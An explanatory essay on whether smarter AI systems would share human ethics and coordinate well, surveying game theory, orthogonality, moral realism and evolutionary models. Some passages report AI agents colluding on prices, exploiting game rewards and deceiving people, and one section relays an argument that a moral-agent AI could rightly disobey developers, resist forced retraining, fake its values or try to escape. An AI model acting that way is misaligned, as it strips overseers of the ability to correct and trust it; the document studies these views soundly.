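# Would advanced AI systems share human ethical values, and would they coordinate any better than humans?

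## The two claims and the ideas needed to judge them

People who think about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how systems more capable than humans would treat humans and one another. Some expect greater intelligence to bring better ethics. Others expect machines to face the same pressures that made people cruel and quarrelsome, and to behave in much the same way. The dispute draws on moral philosophy, evolutionary biology and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), and researchers also run experiments on AI systems to settle parts of it. Human ethical values are the moral concerns most people recognise, such as honesty, fairness and avoiding harm. People rank these differently, so there is no single agreed ranking to give a machine.

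In 2025, Scott Sumner, a macroeconomist best known for the blog The Money Illusion, spoke with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers and their readers. Soares thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Sumner suggested that agents have tended to become more ethical as they became more intelligent, and sounded cautiously hopeful that the pattern would continue past the human level. He made the argument more fully, drawing on the philosopher Richard Rorty's rejection of timeless moral truths, in a debate at the same event for the Doom Debates podcast episode *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025).

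Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, replied in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025). He found the hope only weakly reassuring, because it contains two claims that need separate support.

### Cooperation and inclusion

The cooperation claim is that entities who cooperate will dominate the world, in part because they follow an ethical system at least as advanced as the present human one. McCluskey gives this a probability of over 90%. He guesses that Sumner was extrapolating mainly from human history, and adds that the animal kingdom would show a similar trend, since cooperation among single-celled organisms produced multicellular life.

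The inclusion claim is that humans will be among those with whom the dominant entities cooperate. McCluskey is much less sure of this claim and puts no number on it. The growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests an agent counts for their own sake, seems to him a less reliable trend than economic growth. He suspects that practical drawbacks and benefits have driven most of it. He observes that people mostly know the ethical case against factory-farming chickens, but their behaviour still seems to follow the price. If so, whether humans stay inside an AI system's moral circle would depend on factors that are hard to forecast, such as how burdensome humans are to deal with and whether the AI systems have any altruistic goals that cover humans.

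The 90% is one blogger's judgement, not the result of a calculation. Separating the two claims is more useful than the number, because evidence that AIs would cooperate with each other is easily mistaken for evidence that they would include humans. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes close to accepting the cooperation claim and treats it as bad news. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems might well find it worthwhile to trade favours with each other and leave out humans, who would have little to offer far more capable partners. If so, people could be worse off among machines that cooperate very well than among machines that cooperate badly and might need human allies.

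### The rival view

Sumner's hope depends on cruelty being something like an error, which a smarter agent would make less often. According to the rival view, people act cruelly largely because selection rewarded their ancestors for it and because they could not coordinate on anything better, and neither cause disappears when agents get smarter.

The half about selection concerns motives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls it plausible that evolution selected for vengefulness, aggression, deception and spite towards out-groups in humans, and warns that competitive training could favour similar traits in machines. The half about coordination doesn't depend on bad motives. Its best-known statement is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes a trap where competitors all striving for one thing discover that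 they can get more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who refuse fall behind, so eventually everyone makes the sacrifice and the value is lost. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this process back, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three.

An intelligent competitor in such a race may see exactly where it leads and still have no better move, so the observation that educated people are often kinder does not refute the rival view. But that view has weak points too. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the evolutionary half of the argument, points out that natural selection shaped both humans and the gorillas they now dominate, and asks why an AI system with no such origin would want to dominate anyone. Greater intelligence may also help an agent escape such a race as well as foresee where it leads.

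### Knowing, being moved, and ending up somewhere good

Arguments on both sides tend to slide between three different questions:

- Would AI systems *know* human values? That is, could they tell what most people would count as dishonest, unfair or harmful in a particular case?
- Would those values *move* them? Would the judgement that an act is wrong change what they do, including when the act pays and nobody is looking?
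- Would they reach good *joint outcomes*? Would many such systems, acting at once, produce results that they or anyone else would call good?

A "yes" to any of these leaves the others open. A con artist, for example, needs to understand honesty very well to predict what an honest person would say and what a trusting one would believe. A perfect score on a written ethics test therefore answers the question about knowledge but little else. Hendrycks writes that to expect morality from intelligence alone, someone must believe that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans when AI systems apply them, and that a system which knows about morality will base its decisions on it. He thinks any of these might be true, but that nobody should risk humanity's future on all of them being true.

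In his follow-up post, *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), McCluskey says that psychopaths can empathise when they have a reason to but by default do not bother. This is why he does not expect a moral circle to widen automatically. His evidence is an answer from the AI search engine Perplexity, so the example helps explain the difference between being able to empathise and doing so by default, but it is weak evidence about psychopaths.

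AI systems with the same good aim can still fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, then put both on the same simulated road. Each convention works well when all drivers follow it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the failure rate is not evidence about current systems.

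The same report also describes the opposite case, in which sellers coordinated prices without concern for motorists. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with only two stations. Hammond and colleagues class this as collusion, meaning coordination among some parties at the expense of outsiders. Such algorithms can learn to collude without any developer intending it, because collusion is profitable.

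### Two games

Game theorists have reduced these situations to a few simple models, which later experiments on AI systems often use. The most famous is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

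If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to the column player, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

That result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. Both players here would do better if they both cooperated, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could then raise their own payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but some games have several. When drivers make way for an ambulance, everyone pulling left is one equilibrium and everyone pulling right is another. In the driving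 experiment, each of the two models had learned its part of a different equilibrium.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of four players gets 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The organiser doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. A contribution of 1 becomes 2 in the pot and returns 0.5 to each player, so the giver loses 0.5 while the group gains 1. Everyone finishes with 2 if all four contribute, and with 1 if nobody does. If only one player holds out, that player finishes with 2.5 and the three contributors with 1.5 each. Keeping the unit is always worth 0.5 more than contributing it, however many others contribute, so the only Nash equilibrium among players who care only about their own payoff is for nobody to contribute. The same reasoning applies whenever the multiplier is larger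 than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

Both games are *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by defecting, but if all defect, all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. Fisheries, arms races and shared computing resources can be social dilemmas. A *coordination failure* occurs when a group ends up with a result that is worse for everyone involved than another it could have reached together.

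The payoffs in these games don't depend on how intelligent the players are. A more intelligent player finds the higher-scoring move a little faster, though more intelligent players might also find a way to change the game, for example with a contract that fines defectors. A player's values can change which move is best. Suppose a player counts each point that goes to someone else as worth some fraction *w* of a point of their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so the player cooperates once *w* passes two thirds. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so the threshold drops to one quarter. In the public goods game, a contributor loses 0.5 points and gives 0.5 to each of three others, so contributing is worthwhile once *w* passes one third.

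Enough concern for the other players therefore removes these dilemmas entirely, so Sumner's hope has a sound basis. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that niceness can win if we assume people are about 95% selfish instead of wholly selfish. But in a single round with the payoffs above, 5% concern for others is well below every threshold and changes nobody's move. It could make a difference only in milder dilemmas, or where players meet again and can remember earlier rounds.

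Who the concern is for matters at least as much. Suppose two AI agents, systems that take actions towards a goal, are each buying a scarce drug for a different hospital. The payoffs are patients saved at the agent's own hospital, and "defect" means hoarding. Each agent is honest with its hospital and devoted to its patients, but hoarding is still the better choice whatever the other does. Both hoard, and together they save 2 patients when they could have saved 6. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each AI agent with the people it works for does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. An agent that cared equally about patients in both hospitals would share, but a hospital might not choose to buy that agent.

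### Where an AI system's values would come from

The hospital's choice is a small example of *selection pressure*, a difference in how well variants survive or get copied, which makes some traits more common over time. Small differences compound, so if two versions of an agent start out equally common and one multiplies 5% faster each round, it makes up 92% of the population after fifty rounds. This can happen without anyone wanting or noticing the trait that produces the advantage.

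Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection from competition, since rivals can compete fiercely while none of them adapts or gets replaced. AI systems undergo selection in at least two places. Training favours some patterns of behaviour over others, and then developers, customers and regulators decide which of the finished systems people use, copy or ban. Selection could favour honesty, if buyers can recognise it and will pay for it, or it could favour whatever looks like honesty in a sales demonstration. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith devoted a talk, *Can goodness compete?* (2025), to the worry that good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against their rivals.

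Training is where today's AI systems differ most from evolved animals. Most current AI agents run on a language model, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by humans. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Predicting human text well requires a good model of what humans approve of and resent, along with everything else they write about. At this stage, the network can continue a sermon or a ransom note with equal fluency. Further training narrows that range. Developers show the model examples of the conduct they want. They also have people, or other models working from written principles, compare its answers, then adjust it to make answers like the preferred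 ones more likely. Finally, they reward it for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests.

Pre-training roughly corresponds to knowing human values, and further training to being motivated by them. But an outside observer sees only behaviour, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has adopted the values its trainers rewarded or has only learned what they reward. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might merely understand human morality without caring about it. He thought it more likely that alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend, had generalised, as other learned properties do. He did not think this proved that smarter systems would be easy to align.

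McCluskey is more pessimistic about training as a way to instil goals. He agrees with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligent system trained towards almost any goal would probably end up with a different one, though he has more hope than Yudkowsky that someone will invent an alternative. On the argument from moral progress, he writes in the follow-up post that uncertainty about where moral circles are heading should be enough to bring a sensible person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe below 90%, but that lowering it to 50% would require analysing the goals AI systems are likely to be trained to follow.

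## Arguments that greater intelligence would bring moral values

The most ambitious argument for Sumner's hope tries to show that a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond humans at almost every intellectual task, could not help being good. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There are moral truths that good enough reasoning can find.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Whoever accepts a moral truth is moved by it.
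4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung rejects a version of this argument that he takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström. One premise combines moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, with the assumption that reasoning can discover which ones. Another is motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong involves having some motive not to do it. Externalists think someone can sincerely make that judgment and have no such motive.

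Realism and internalism are both mainstream views. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. In the same group, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the real share is probably smaller.

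### Finding moral truths

Realists often compare morality with mathematics. Maria Sekatskaya (2026) writes in *Against Coercion* that a human, an AI system and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly will agree about the result, and that moral truths might be similar. The blog essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that an AI system able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and that if it can work out facts about numbers, which no instrument can detect, it should be able to work out moral facts too. A commenter replied that proofs start from axioms. Euclid's postulate about parallel lines seemed self-evident until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. An intelligent being with different moral axioms might likewise build a coherent system in which much of what humans think good would be wrong.

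The comparison with mathematics therefore helps only if reasoning can also discover the right starting points. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that it sometimes can. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone. Yet his preference looks irrational. If one goal can be irrational, then turning the world into paperclips, the usual goal of the imaginary rogue AI in this debate, may be irrational too. The blogger thinks a superintelligence would see this and stop, but puts moral realism at only about 85% likely and, after working through the objections, ends up close to 50% on whether intelligence and goals are independent.

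The second premise, that a superintelligence would find the moral truths, doesn't follow from their existence. Sekatskaya notes that experts in ethics still disagree about when it is right to lie or break a promise, and gives humans and AI systems only "a decent chance" of agreeing even if moral realism is correct. The blogger expects general intelligence to overcome such difficulties. Nobody would expect a superintelligence to reject evolution while reasoning superbly about everything else, though a few clever people do, and by the same reasoning we shouldn't expect it to have a blind spot about morality. One answer is that errors about biology lead to failed predictions, which give almost any system a reason to correct them, whereas an error about right and wrong might never reduce the number of paperclips a paperclip maximiser makes.

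Finding moral truths may also take more than reasoning. Francis Rhys Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, reports the philosopher David Pearce's claim that pain and pleasure directly reveal what is bad and good, so any advanced system that could examine its own pain and pleasure would learn the moral facts. A system without feelings would have to learn them another way. Ward also writes that nobody ever doubted that advanced AI systems would understand *human* values. Understanding human values is easier than finding moral truths, because a system can learn what people call wrong without settling whether they are right.

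### Being moved by them

Even if the first two premises are true and a superintelligence knows everything there is to know about ethics, it doesn't follow that the system will act ethically. Only the third premise, internalism, connects moral knowledge to conduct, so the argument depends most on it.

The argument requires a strong form of internalism. Dung explains that many philosophers accept only a conditional form, in which people who judge that they ought to do something are motivated to do it if they are psychologically normal, practically rational, or meet some other condition. An AI system might not meet that condition. On many versions, other motives can also outweigh the moral one. Someone who thinks it wrong to fly may feel some reluctance but book the ticket anyway. Similarly, a superintelligence might have a faint motive to spare people and a much stronger one to use their land.

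Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and thinks the conclusion still fails. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice but is completely unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps the professor lacks the real concept, or uses "wrong" in inverted commas to mean what other people call wrong. Strong internalism likewise allows for a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's moral judgement wasn't sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

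His reply shows that the argument relies on two meanings of "accept". If accepting a moral truth means being able to state it, explain it and apply it to new cases, a superintelligence would probably accept whatever moral truths it found, but the third premise would be false of amoralists. If accepting a moral truth includes having the matching motive, amoralists are not counterexamples to the third premise, but intelligence no longer guarantees acceptance.

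Realists need not accept the third premise either. Sekatskaya, who takes realism seriously, stresses that recognising an obligation is different from being compelled to fulfil it. People can and often do break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and blaming them makes sense only because they can. The blogger replies that humans fail to do what they know is right through weakness of will, which a fully rational AI system would not have. This reply helps only if a superintelligence has to be rational in this demanding sense.

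### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that greater intelligence does not bring moral values. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, such as money, which it wants as a means to something else. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes meet at right angles and a point's position on one axis gives no information about its position on the other.

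Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays could be very intelligent in this sense, even if philosophers may call him irrational. So could a machine that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom focuses on this skill because it determines how much a system can change the world, whether or not anyone would call the system wise.

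Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but doesn't depend on it. Bostrom argues that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them. A highly intelligent system might also never form those beliefs, or might have a mind so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs and desires. He thinks the thesis could hold even if moral facts moved everyone who fully understood them, because an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. Ward, by contrast, writes that the strongest moral realist views would contradict the thesis. They disagree about whether a system could plan that well without moral understanding, and neither offers a way to test this.

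Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis. He considers the original false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be less intelligent is unlikely to stay intelligent, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. Setting such goals aside, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. His main argument is that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal G that no efficient algorithm could pursue in the real world. A human society would then have to fail to build such an algorithm even if it tried for a million years, with huge resources and every incentive. No pattern of rewards or evolutionary pressures could produce one either. Since Armstrong counts a society as an algorithm too, even a rich society that badly wanted G for itself could not achieve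 it. He thinks this last consequence contradicts everything people know about human nature.

Armstrong admits that the later consequences all follow from the first, so they show how much the denier is claiming but add no independent evidence. He is more cautious about systems that people could build, arguing only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals.

In a forum draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong describes two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for superintelligences built by humans. There might be a few goals that none of them could have, or they might all converge on the same small set of goals. The hope that intelligence brings morality usually depends on convergence. Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, because every attempt by designers to prevent it would have to fail. He also asks why goals that escape their designers' control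 should all become alike rather than vary. He quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is weaker than the argument, because a superintelligence, unlike a chess computer, would have information about hunger.

### Whether moral thinking is part of intelligence

Another objection to the thesis is based on what intelligence involves. Dung finds one version in the work of Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and it should realize that making paperclips is not all that matters. In Peter Railton's version, which draws partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If he is right, it might be hard to remove moral sensitivity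 from an intelligent system without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton presents this as a tendency and allows for exceptions.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as independent of final goals but leaves open how intelligence is connected with moral reasoning. He allows that a superintelligence might give the best answers in the world to the question of what it ought to do, but it would still need a motive to act on them. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Dung compares such a system to a football player who wants their own team to win. If that goal changed, the player might join the other side and make the team less likely to win, so changing it is a bad idea by the player's current goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to adopt morality would likewise decide against it, because its future self would make fewer paperclips.

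Bostrom lists cases in which an agent might change its final goals. For example, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it. Such a change could make an AI system more trustworthy without any moral insight, because the system would choose the change to serve its old goal.

People seem to revise even their deepest goals, and Dung has two answers to this. The first is that the true final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This looks doubtful, since hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on another goal. The second is that AI systems may get their goals differently. Reinforcement learning, which is also used on language models, trains a system by reward, and developers can choose almost any reward. Systems trained to maximise the score in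 a video game have become very skilled at exploits that ignore the game's purpose, such as moving in circles forever to collect points. Dung takes this as a sign that a system's goal is independent of its ability to reach it.

This evidence has two gaps. Dung treats the reward as the system's goal, but Ward notes that a system trained on a reward may not adopt it as a goal. Dung also leaves open whether many different rewards could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks, rather than just one game. If only some rewards could, intelligence would limit which goals a system could have. He says a critic of the thesis would have to show that a system needs certain final goals before it can learn certain abilities. Railton's idea might become such an argument if a system had to care about people to learn to understand them, but psychopathy in humans is weak evidence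 about machines.

### Goals that a system has to learn

The football player's reasoning assumes a definite goal to protect. Steve Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a superintelligence might not start with one. He points out that even a paperclip is hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long that are too small to hold any paper, or clips inside a computer simulation. Programmers could never answer all such questions in advance, so a system with a goal of any real complexity would have to learn what its goal was. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for judging a final goal looks like a deeper final goal. Petersen's solution is for the system to seek coherence. It could adjust its goals and beliefs to fit one another, treating none of them as beyond revision, much as people do when they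 work out what they really want.

Coherence alone may not make anyone good. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. He then uses Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example, in which Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Hortense seems less like one person with an odd taste than two people in conflict. Petersen concludes that an agent with coherent plans has to cooperate with its future selves.

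Petersen argues that a superintelligent paperclip maker would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, and that this would plausibly amount to ethical reasoning. Software can copy itself, so there may be no sharp line between its future self and a successor. The system would therefore plan on behalf of its successors, and would see that it was itself a successor of its human designers. To find out what its goal was, it would have to ask why they wanted paperclips, and would learn that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are in turn connected with those of other people, so the system would try to reconcile those too.

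Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical in this way at about 30%, because several plausible claims all have to be true. He gives no separate probabilities, but six independent claims with an 82% chance each would produce that figure. The least secure claim seems to be that a superintelligence that understands its designers' goals would come to share them. A daughter may know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a lawyer and still become a drummer. Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. He thinks humanity would still be in serious trouble if someone could specify a paperclip precisely, down to the alloy and tolerances, and if maximising the number of these were enough to drive a superintelligence.

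### What is possible and what is likely

As with Petersen's system, nobody writes the goals of today's language models into them line by line. In 2012, Bostrom expected that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Developers have since produced systems that discuss human values fluently, but this does not show whether the systems hold those values.

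In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, objects to the "practical" version of the orthogonality thesis. He agrees that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from goals to that degree. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that the two are largely but not entirely independent. In the usual story, the paperclip maximiser masters human moral philosophy to deceive people, but never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this could happen but denies that it is trivial.

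His objection is compatible with what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that it might not be easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal. The thesis therefore does not establish how likely a particular method of building AI is to produce a dangerous one. Systems trained on human writing start from an enormous record of what people care about, so their goals could be close to human ones even if the range of possible goals is vast. They also may not have a single goal. Aaronson suggests that ChatGPT's goal could be to be friendly and helpful, or to predict the next word, or both, or neither, depending on the level of description. He puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at about 2%.

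Armstrong had already argued that real developers will aim at a narrow range of goals with particular methods. For them, he writes, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that they have to work to instil them. That warning applies even if Aaronson's point about likelihood is right.

Aaronson cites as evidence that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that most of the great scientists of the 1930s despised Nazism. A commenter under the blog essay on orthogonality replies that knowledge helps people pursue the goals they already have. A child who learns that stealing hurts the victim may stop, because the child already dislikes hurting people, but the same lesson would not change a psychopath. Training on human writing might give an AI system a similar dislike of hurting people. If so, the dislike would come from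 the text and the training, and there would be no reason to expect more intelligence to make the system kinder. The same text also contains a lot of instruction in how to manipulate people.

### An AI better than its makers

In the Doom Debates discussion, Sumner followed Rorty, so his argument does not need moral truths that hold for every mind. As McCluskey understands the position, moral claims can be true in a weaker sense that depends on a society and its history. McCluskey likes this view, but it makes the argument harder to extend to AI in one way. Moral truths that depend on history need not bind a newcomer with no part in that history, whereas the truths in the numbered argument would bind everyone. A system trained on human writing does have at least some connection with that history, though.

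Sumner claims that an unaligned AI is likely to have better ethics than an aligned one. If Nazis had built a superintelligence and aligned it with their values, it would have shared their hatred of Jews. Sumner expects that it would have had more empathy for Jews if they had failed to align it. Modern culture is probably still making moral mistakes, and a wiser AI could correct some of them.

McCluskey thinks this is partly right, but that it probably depends on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. An intelligent system that notices a conflict between two principles has to give one up, and it might keep the kinder one. If its values were cruel but consistent, it would not have to make that choice. The example also sets a very low standard, because even a paperclip maximiser that Nazis had built by accident would not hate Jews, though it would not care about them or anyone else.

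McCluskey attributes much of the moral circle's growth to changes in the relative strength of competing principles. People sometimes mistreat animals because cheap resources help their children prosper, and this motive has weakened as societies have grown richer. People also sometimes protect animals to signal to other people that they are cooperative, and such signals matter more now that people deal with many strangers. Caring for dogs works better as a signal than caring for octopuses, partly because dogs can show gratitude. McCluskey sees no obvious reason for superintelligences to signal to one another in this way, so he does not expect their moral circle to widen for the same reasons.

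### Being moral without sharing human values

If Sumner is right about the Nazis, their failure to align the machine would have been good. The same could be true of other developers, so an AI system might be moral without sharing its developers' values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad split the alignment problem into the normative question of which values AI systems should have and the technical question of how to make them act on those values. A superintelligence that discovered moral truth and followed it would answer the normative question for itself, perhaps with an answer that most people reject.

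If a chicken's suffering matters as much as a person's, for instance, a system that discovered this and was motivated by it might close every poultry farm in the world, whatever farmers, shoppers and voters wanted. Some people would welcome this as moral progress, but the system would not be aligned with current human values. Dung goes further and writes that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it, and the blogger agrees. The argument from moral realism may therefore not reassure readers who hoped it would show that humanity would survive.

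Sekatskaya's paper, published in November 2026, examines the same gap under the name "natural alignment", in which AI systems keep or develop values in line with human morality without anyone forcing them to. If realism is true and an AI system is a genuine moral agent, it will agree with its developers only as far as their list of values is correct. Where the list conflicts with the moral truth, the system will have a duty to disobey. Sekatskaya thinks one obvious conflict would be over the system's own status, since developers treat it as a tool and it might conclude that it is a moral agent.

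AI systems might instead acquire something like a human moral sense from human writing and training, and keep it because it helps them benefit from cooperation. Sekatskaya considers the objection that a system able to rewrite itself could delete this moral sense as soon as it no longer needed humans. She replies with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. People with a moral sense would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and risked no punishment. An AI system that truly identified with its values could likewise refuse to delete them. Sekatskaya thinks this would require legal rights for such systems, including protection from forced retraining, because a system under coercion would have reason to fake its values and try to escape.

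People turn down the pill by the same logic as the football player, because taking it would be terrible judged by what they care about now. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would turn down a pill that would make it compassionate. The thought experiment therefore gives some reason to hope that an intelligent system with good values would keep them, but no reason to think that intelligence would produce good values.

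## Evolutionary theory: where cruelty and cooperation come from, and whether AI systems would be selected for either

If greater intelligence does not produce good values, they must have another source. In humans, natural selection laid much of the groundwork, and it left people able both to nurse strangers and to massacre them. Evolutionary theorists have worked out fairly exactly when each kind of behaviour spreads. Their results help to predict what competing AI systems would be like, though they have no bearing on what is right. These predictions depend on selection acting on AI systems in a similar way, which is the main point of dispute.

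### When kindness pays

Biologists call an act altruistic when it lowers the actor's own chances of leaving descendants and raises someone else's. A gene for such acts should disappear, since animals without it can receive help without giving any. Yet vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives tending the queen and her larvae. Several mechanisms can explain this. In the simplest models, each mechanism favors altruism under its own condition, where helping lowers the helper's reproductive success by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*.

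Kin selection works because relatives share genes. Two full siblings have a one in two chance of sharing a given gene by descent, and two cousins one in eight. Helping spreads if the relative's gain in offspring, *b*, multiplied by that chance, exceeds the helper's loss, *c*, a condition known as Hamilton's rule. A gene that causes its bearer to have one fewer child can therefore spread if it gives a sister more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight.

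Under direct reciprocity, an animal helps another that will later help in return. Selection can favour this if the chance that the two meet again is greater than *c*/*b*, the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Under indirect reciprocity, third parties who have heard about the good deed help the helper, so the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation has to exceed *c*/*b*. Groups with many helpers may also outgrow or defeat groups with few, even though selfish members do better than helpers within any one group. This competition favours helping most when there are many small groups.

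The same mechanisms limit kindness. Kin selection does not favour helping non-relatives, and reciprocity does not favour helping those who can never repay the favour or affect the helper's reputation. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother will then mate again sooner. Infanticide accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. It requires no malice, since selection favours it when a male that cared for all cubs alike would leave fewer of his own.

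### Who meets whom

The prisoner's dilemma shows how fast selection can work. Suppose 90% of agents in a large population always cooperate, 10% always defect, and they meet in random pairs. A cooperator earns 3 from another cooperator and 0 from a defector, so cooperators average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A defector earns 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, so defectors average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Each type then multiplies in proportion to its payoff, and the process repeats.

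| Rounds of copying | Cooperators' share | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

In every round the type that scores better gains ground, and in every round the population as a whole becomes poorer.

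Cooperators lose out because pairing is random. Suppose instead that each agent meets its own type with probability *r*, and a random partner the rest of the time. When cooperators are very rare, they earn 3 from each other and almost nothing from defectors, for an average of about 3*r*. Defectors average about 1, so cooperators can spread once *r* exceeds 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators earn 3, while a rare defector earns 1 from its own type and 5 from everyone else, an average of 5 − 4*r*. That average falls below 3 once *r* exceeds 1/2, and cooperators then take over completely. Between the two thresholds, both types persist. At *r* = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators.

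Competition between groups produces the same two thresholds, as Taylor and Nowak showed in *Transforming the Dilemma* (2007). In their model, successful groups grow and occasionally split, and each split eliminates another group. The ratio *m*/(*m* + *n*) replaces *r*, where *m* is the number of groups and *n* is the largest size a group can reach. If groups hold up to ten members, cooperators can spread when rare if there are more than five groups, and take over if there are more than ten.

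Repeated meetings also help. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. If there is a 90% chance of another round each time, a pair meets ten times on average, and two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. A constant defector who meets one of them earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14, so defectors can't invade. With these payoffs, Taylor and Nowak's formula requires the chance of another round to be above one half. Tit-for-tat has a harder time getting started, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 per partner while they earn 10 from each other. But tit-for-tat players would need to meet each other only about 5% of the time to earn more than the defectors. A single mistaken defection can start a long cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, so more forgiving versions do better where mistakes happen.

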